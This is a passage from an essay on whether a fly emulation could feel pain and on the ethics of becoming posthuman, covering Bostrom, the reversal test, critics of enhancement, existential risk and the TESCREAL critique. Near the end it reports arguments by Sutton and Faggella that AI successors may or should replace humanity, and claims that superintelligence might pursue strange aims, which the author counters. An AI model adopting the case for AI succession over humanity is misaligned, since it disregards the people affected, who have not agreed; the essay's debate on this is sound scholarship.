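For a functionalist, these gaps are strong evidence that the model has no experience, because it lacks much of the organisation that might make a fly conscious. Integrated information theory and Searle's argument also count against experience in any fly model on a conventional computer, however accurate. People who disagree about whether a perfect emulation would be conscious can therefore agree that Eon's fly probably isn't.

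In the video-game projects, stimulating a neuron isn't painful just because it is called a punishment neuron. The dopamine signal in the Doom project might look like pain because, in a living fly, such cells can help teach the animal to avoid whatever hurt it. In a model that can't learn, the signal only briefly changes some activity, then disappears.

The possibility that a model feels something would be harder to dismiss if it had continuous activity, working memory and learning, especially if it also gave up food to avoid damaging heat and made that trade-off differently when hungry. Caitlin Lienkaemper told the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is complete enough for people to trust a measurement based on it. These signs would therefore not prove that the model felt anything, but they would make Sandberg's precautions worth taking. Fly modellers could follow them with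 little loss to their research by leaving out the neurons that detect damaging heat, unless they wanted to study those neurons.

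## Should humanity try to become posthuman?

There is a good case for letting adults enhance themselves, at least in moderate steps they can stop or reverse. The case for making the whole species posthuman is much weaker, because nobody knows what posthuman life would be like and most people affected would have no say. A related dispute, over whether AI systems should one day replace humanity, became more prominent in 2025.

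### Goods that humans cannot reach

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, argues that our brains may keep us from imagining some of the best possible ways to live, just as chimpanzees can't understand philosophy or what it is like to be human. Death also limits what we can become. Beethoven and Goethe might have reached new levels of maturity if they had stayed healthy for centuries, though Bostrom admits that they might have become rigid and grumpy instead. He thinks the possibility of great unknown goods is a reason to explore posthuman ways of living.

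He does not think this means giving up our present values. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it if you knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. A posthuman art form might meet that standard even though nobody alive could appreciate it.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman in some way could be good for most people alive now. A vastly longer healthy life would by itself count as posthuman.

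His main argument for the first claim is that posthumans could live far more kinds of life than humans can, so it would be surprising if the human ones included all the best. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. If a traveller reports that plains, forests and a sea stretch to the horizon, the tribe should expect to find something valuable there.

But a larger range of possible lives also brings more dangers, including lives that would be terrible. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched and wants people to aim for the good ones, but his own argument implies that people may be unable to tell in advance which lives are good. This is a strong reason to explore in small steps, as he recommends.

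Bostrom also thinks people want longer lives more than they admit. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the same survey, 64% said that reaching that age would be worth a lifetime of eating carefully, exercising and avoiding alcohol. His essay deliberately leaves out cost, risk and the effects on society, so it shows at most that becoming posthuman could be good for someone, and doesn't settle whether humanity should try.

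### The reversal test

The reversal test that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen applies to intelligence comes from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). They designed it to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About half should have preferred the other gift, but roughly 90% kept the one they had.

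Suppose a critic thinks that a safe treatment to make everyone slightly more intelligent would be bad overall, perhaps because people would invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would be good. A critic who says no must believe that a small change in either direction would make things worse, and needs to explain why humanity happens to be at a level where that is true.

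Sometimes there is a good explanation. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and redesign their buildings. Bostrom and Ord think the usual explanations fail for intelligence:

- Evolution may have found the best level. But bigger brains used to cost scarce food and make childbirth more dangerous, and modern farming and surgery have reduced both costs.
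- Society would have to adapt, for example by rewriting school courses. But it would pay this cost once, and the benefits would last.
- The results might be unexpectedly bad. But they might also be unexpectedly good, and more intelligent people could prevent some disasters.

Persson and Savulescu give a more serious answer. They argue that greater intelligence without better morals would put more people in a position to cause a catastrophe, which is a specific reason to expect the harm to outweigh the benefit.

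Bostrom and Ord also tell a story that takes all these considerations into account. A poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors give everyone a permanent treatment that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, which almost anyone would support. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent unless they do something about it. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop this. The result is the same as giving the treatment to a healthy population, so doing that should be good too.

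The best objection draws on an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with equally good or better ones. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) illustrates this with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but the new children don't make up for the loss of the first. Similarly, new ways of life may not make up for the loss of existing human ones. Raising or lowering intelligence could destroy some of what people now value, so a critic can oppose both without believing that the present level is ideal.

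Nebel accepts that the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh this reason. The poison story suggests that the benefits usually would for small changes, since few people would add poison to preserve the culture they had. Larger changes would destroy more of what exists. Bostrom and Ord also concede that their test is less decisive for larger changes, because a peak is more likely to lie in a wide range than in a narrow one. The test therefore supports modest enhancement much better than it supports becoming posthuman.

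### Fukuyama on equal rights

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights because they all share an essential human quality, which he called "Factor X". If technology gave some people a different nature, they might claim greater rights, and ordinary people might lose some of theirs. He feared this would destroy the basis of liberal democracy.

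Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that "dignity" can mean either a right to basic respect or a kind of moral excellence, and that posthumans could have both. Bostrom also denies that there is a fixed amount of respect to share out. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and could extend it to posthumans without taking it from anyone else.

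The history is less reassuring than he suggests. Those groups never differed from everyone else in a way that justified denying them equal status, whereas posthumans would have different abilities. And the greater worry is whether posthumans would respect ordinary humans.

Bostrom answers that laws already protect the weak from the strong. The tallest 90% of people could enslave the shortest 10%, for example, but they don't. This is a good answer if enhanced people vary widely in ability and overlap with everyone else, but not if one being, or a small group, is powerful enough to take over the world. Bostrom thinks anyone who wants to create such a being has a duty to make sure first that it would be humane.

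### Habermas and Sandel on designing children

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a child whose parents had chosen her genes might not feel like the sole author of her own life. A teenager can reject her parents' advice or their religion, but she can't argue with a decision they built into her body before she was born. He thought this might damage the equal relationship that free people should have with one another.

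Bostrom replies that nobody chooses their own genes, so a child whose parents selected her genes has just as much choice as one who got them by chance. If she is healthier and more talented as a result, she may have more choice. He adds that similar predictions made in the 1970s about children born through IVF proved wrong.

This answers the claim that she would have less freedom, but only partly answers the claim about her relationship with her parents. A girl whose parents paid for musical talent may feel that she owes them a career in music. Parents already pressure children this way without choosing their genes, and good parents could avoid it in either case. The objection is also weaker for embryo selection as it exists in 2026, since choosing among ten embryos for a gain of a few IQ points is far from designing a person.

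Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objected mainly to the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004) he argued that parents should accept their children as gifts and be "open to the unbidden", meaning what they did not choose. He thought that trying to control a child's traits would make parents less humble. It would also weaken solidarity, because successful people who see their talents as partly luck have a reason to share with the less fortunate, and they might feel less obliged to share if they saw those talents as something their parents had bought.

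Sandel's view may pass the reversal test. He also dislikes ambitious parents who fill their children's days with coaching, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that he seems to want parents to have less control than they have now.

Bostrom makes a better reply to Leon Kass, another critic, who called human nature a special gift. Nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and a capacity for cruelty, and people are right to refuse them. Sandel accepts medical treatment, so he has to explain why curing a poor memory respects the gift while improving an average one does not. His argument still gives parents a good reason to examine their motives, but it has much less force against an adult who wants to improve her own memory.

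### Agar on radical enhancement

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human limits. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argued that much of what we value depends on the kind of beings we are, so even if posthumans loved their lives, that would not make it good for us to become like them.

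For example, someone who trains for years to run a marathon in under three hours may value the struggle and the company of other runners. Training that took ten minutes off her time would help her achieve what she cares about, but a body that could finish the race in five minutes would make running it pointless.

Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults have lost many of a small child's interests and most of the child's memories, but few people think growing up is bad for children. He thinks people could become posthuman slowly and by choice, while keeping their memories, relationships and old abilities.

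The comparison is good but has limits. A small child has no marriage, career or settled ideals to lose, and the adults around her can confirm that adult life is worth having. Nobody can confirm that about posthuman life. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who doesn't want him to change. Agar's argument is therefore a good reason not to push everyone towards radical enhancement, but a weaker reason to stop someone who understands the risks and wants it.

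### Why stagnation could count as a catastrophe

Bostrom defines existential risk to include a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. By this definition, a world government that permanently banned enhancement would cause an existential catastrophe if posthuman lives could be far better than human ones, because the ban would rule out those lives as surely as extinction would. This would be true even if people then lived comfortably for another million years, which most people would probably call a success. A ban that later generations could lift would not count.

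Someone who thinks ordinary human lives are good enough can reject this conclusion and still want to prevent extinction. The broad definition matters most to people who already believe that humanity's best possibilities are posthuman.

It also creates a conflict between speed and safety. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues for developing enhancement as quickly as possible, other things being equal, because 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. But he puts avoiding existential catastrophe above everything else. A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy:

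1. At 150,000 deaths a day, a delay of one year costs about 55 million lives, if the technology would have saved all of them.
2. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so 55 million is about 0.7% of them.
3. A one-year delay therefore saves more of the people alive today than it costs if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

Counting future generations makes the case for safety far stronger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that a utilitarian who gives future people equal weight should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. This argument linked transhumanism to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

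### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think this hope for a posthuman future has done harm already. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements:

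- transhumanism
- extropianism, the early Californian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects superintelligence to transform the world suddenly
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through space
- rationalism, an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say these prejudices lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers avoid accountability. They want researchers to build AI for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety procedures for a system when they know what it is for.

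In 2023, James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored left-wing transhumanists who want equal access to enhancement. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (*Asterisk*, 2024) objected to treating such different movements as one ideology. Globaia, which summarises the paper for a general audience, adds that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

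Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley promoted both, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the extropians' mailing list in 1996. But a shared history doesn't show that a project is wrong now, and AI companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to build AGI. The paper's proposal to build AI for defined tasks doesn't depend on this history, and people who reject the rest of the paper could still support it.

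Transhumanists usually answer the charge of eugenics by pointing out that eugenicists relied on state coercion. Bostrom treats the eugenicists' record as a reason to distrust government plans to improve people, and wants individuals to choose for themselves. This is a strong answer to the charge of coercion, but a weaker one to disabled people who fear that society will value and support them less if most parents select against their condition.

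### Would it matter if digital successors replaced us?

People who want to become posthuman usually hope to be part of the posthuman future themselves, but others would accept a future that belongs entirely to AI. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He thought people could choose to see such successors as offspring and be proud of them.

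Daniel Faggella, who organised a meeting on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, wants humanity to build what he calls a "worthy successor". By this he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious, among other things.

Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that humanity should choose not to build superintelligence, an argument that also counts against Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book that a superintelligence made with existing methods would probably have strange aims and leave behind little that people would value. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested in October 2025 that the idea of succession appeals to AI developers partly because it makes their work feel less troubling. He may be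 right, but that wouldn't show that the idea is false.

Bostrom had already considered a simpler case in *Transhumanist Values*, in which someone painlessly kills all six billion people then alive and replaces them with six billion similar ones. The replacements would not make up for the deaths. The same would be true if the replacements were digital and happier. Forced replacement would therefore be terribly wrong even if Faggella's successor were everything he hopes for.

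Gradual replacement is a harder case. Suppose nobody dies early, but each generation chooses to have fewer children until only conscious, happy AI systems remain. On Cohen's view, something valuable would still be lost, because human families, languages and traditions would end. Someone who cares only about total happiness might see no loss. But even that person should regret the change if the AI systems had no experiences, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

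### Choosing for oneself and for the species

Much of the disagreement is about who makes the choice and who has to live with it:

| Choice | Who lives with the result | Have they agreed to it? |
|---|---|---|
| An adult enhances herself | Mostly the adult | Yes |
| Parents select or edit genes | The child, and perhaps her descendants | No, though parents make other choices for her too |
| A government bans or requires enhancement | Everyone in the country | Only through politics |
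| A developer builds AI that could replace humanity | Everyone, including future generations | Almost nobody has |

Bostrom defends broad freedom in the first two cases. He would let society step in when a choice seriously affects other people or when a future child needs protection from harmful genetic changes. The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a much stricter rule in 2002. They called for a treaty that would make inheritable genetic changes a crime against humanity, because they feared that posthumans and ordinary humans might try to wipe each other out. Such a treaty would also take the choice away from everyone, including parents who only wanted to spare a child from disease.

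Individual choices to enhance can put pressure on everyone else to do the same. If nearly all adults enhanced themselves, the few who refused might struggle to find work or follow public debate, even though nobody had forced them to change. Governments could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing an income and ordinary schools to people who refuse, and by introducing new enhancements slowly enough to see their effects.

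Building a superintelligence that could displace humanity is different, because no individual can opt out and the result might be permanent. Sutton claims that no single authority speaks for humanity. If he is right, a few developers are more likely to decide for everyone, but the lack of such an authority doesn't give them the right to do so.
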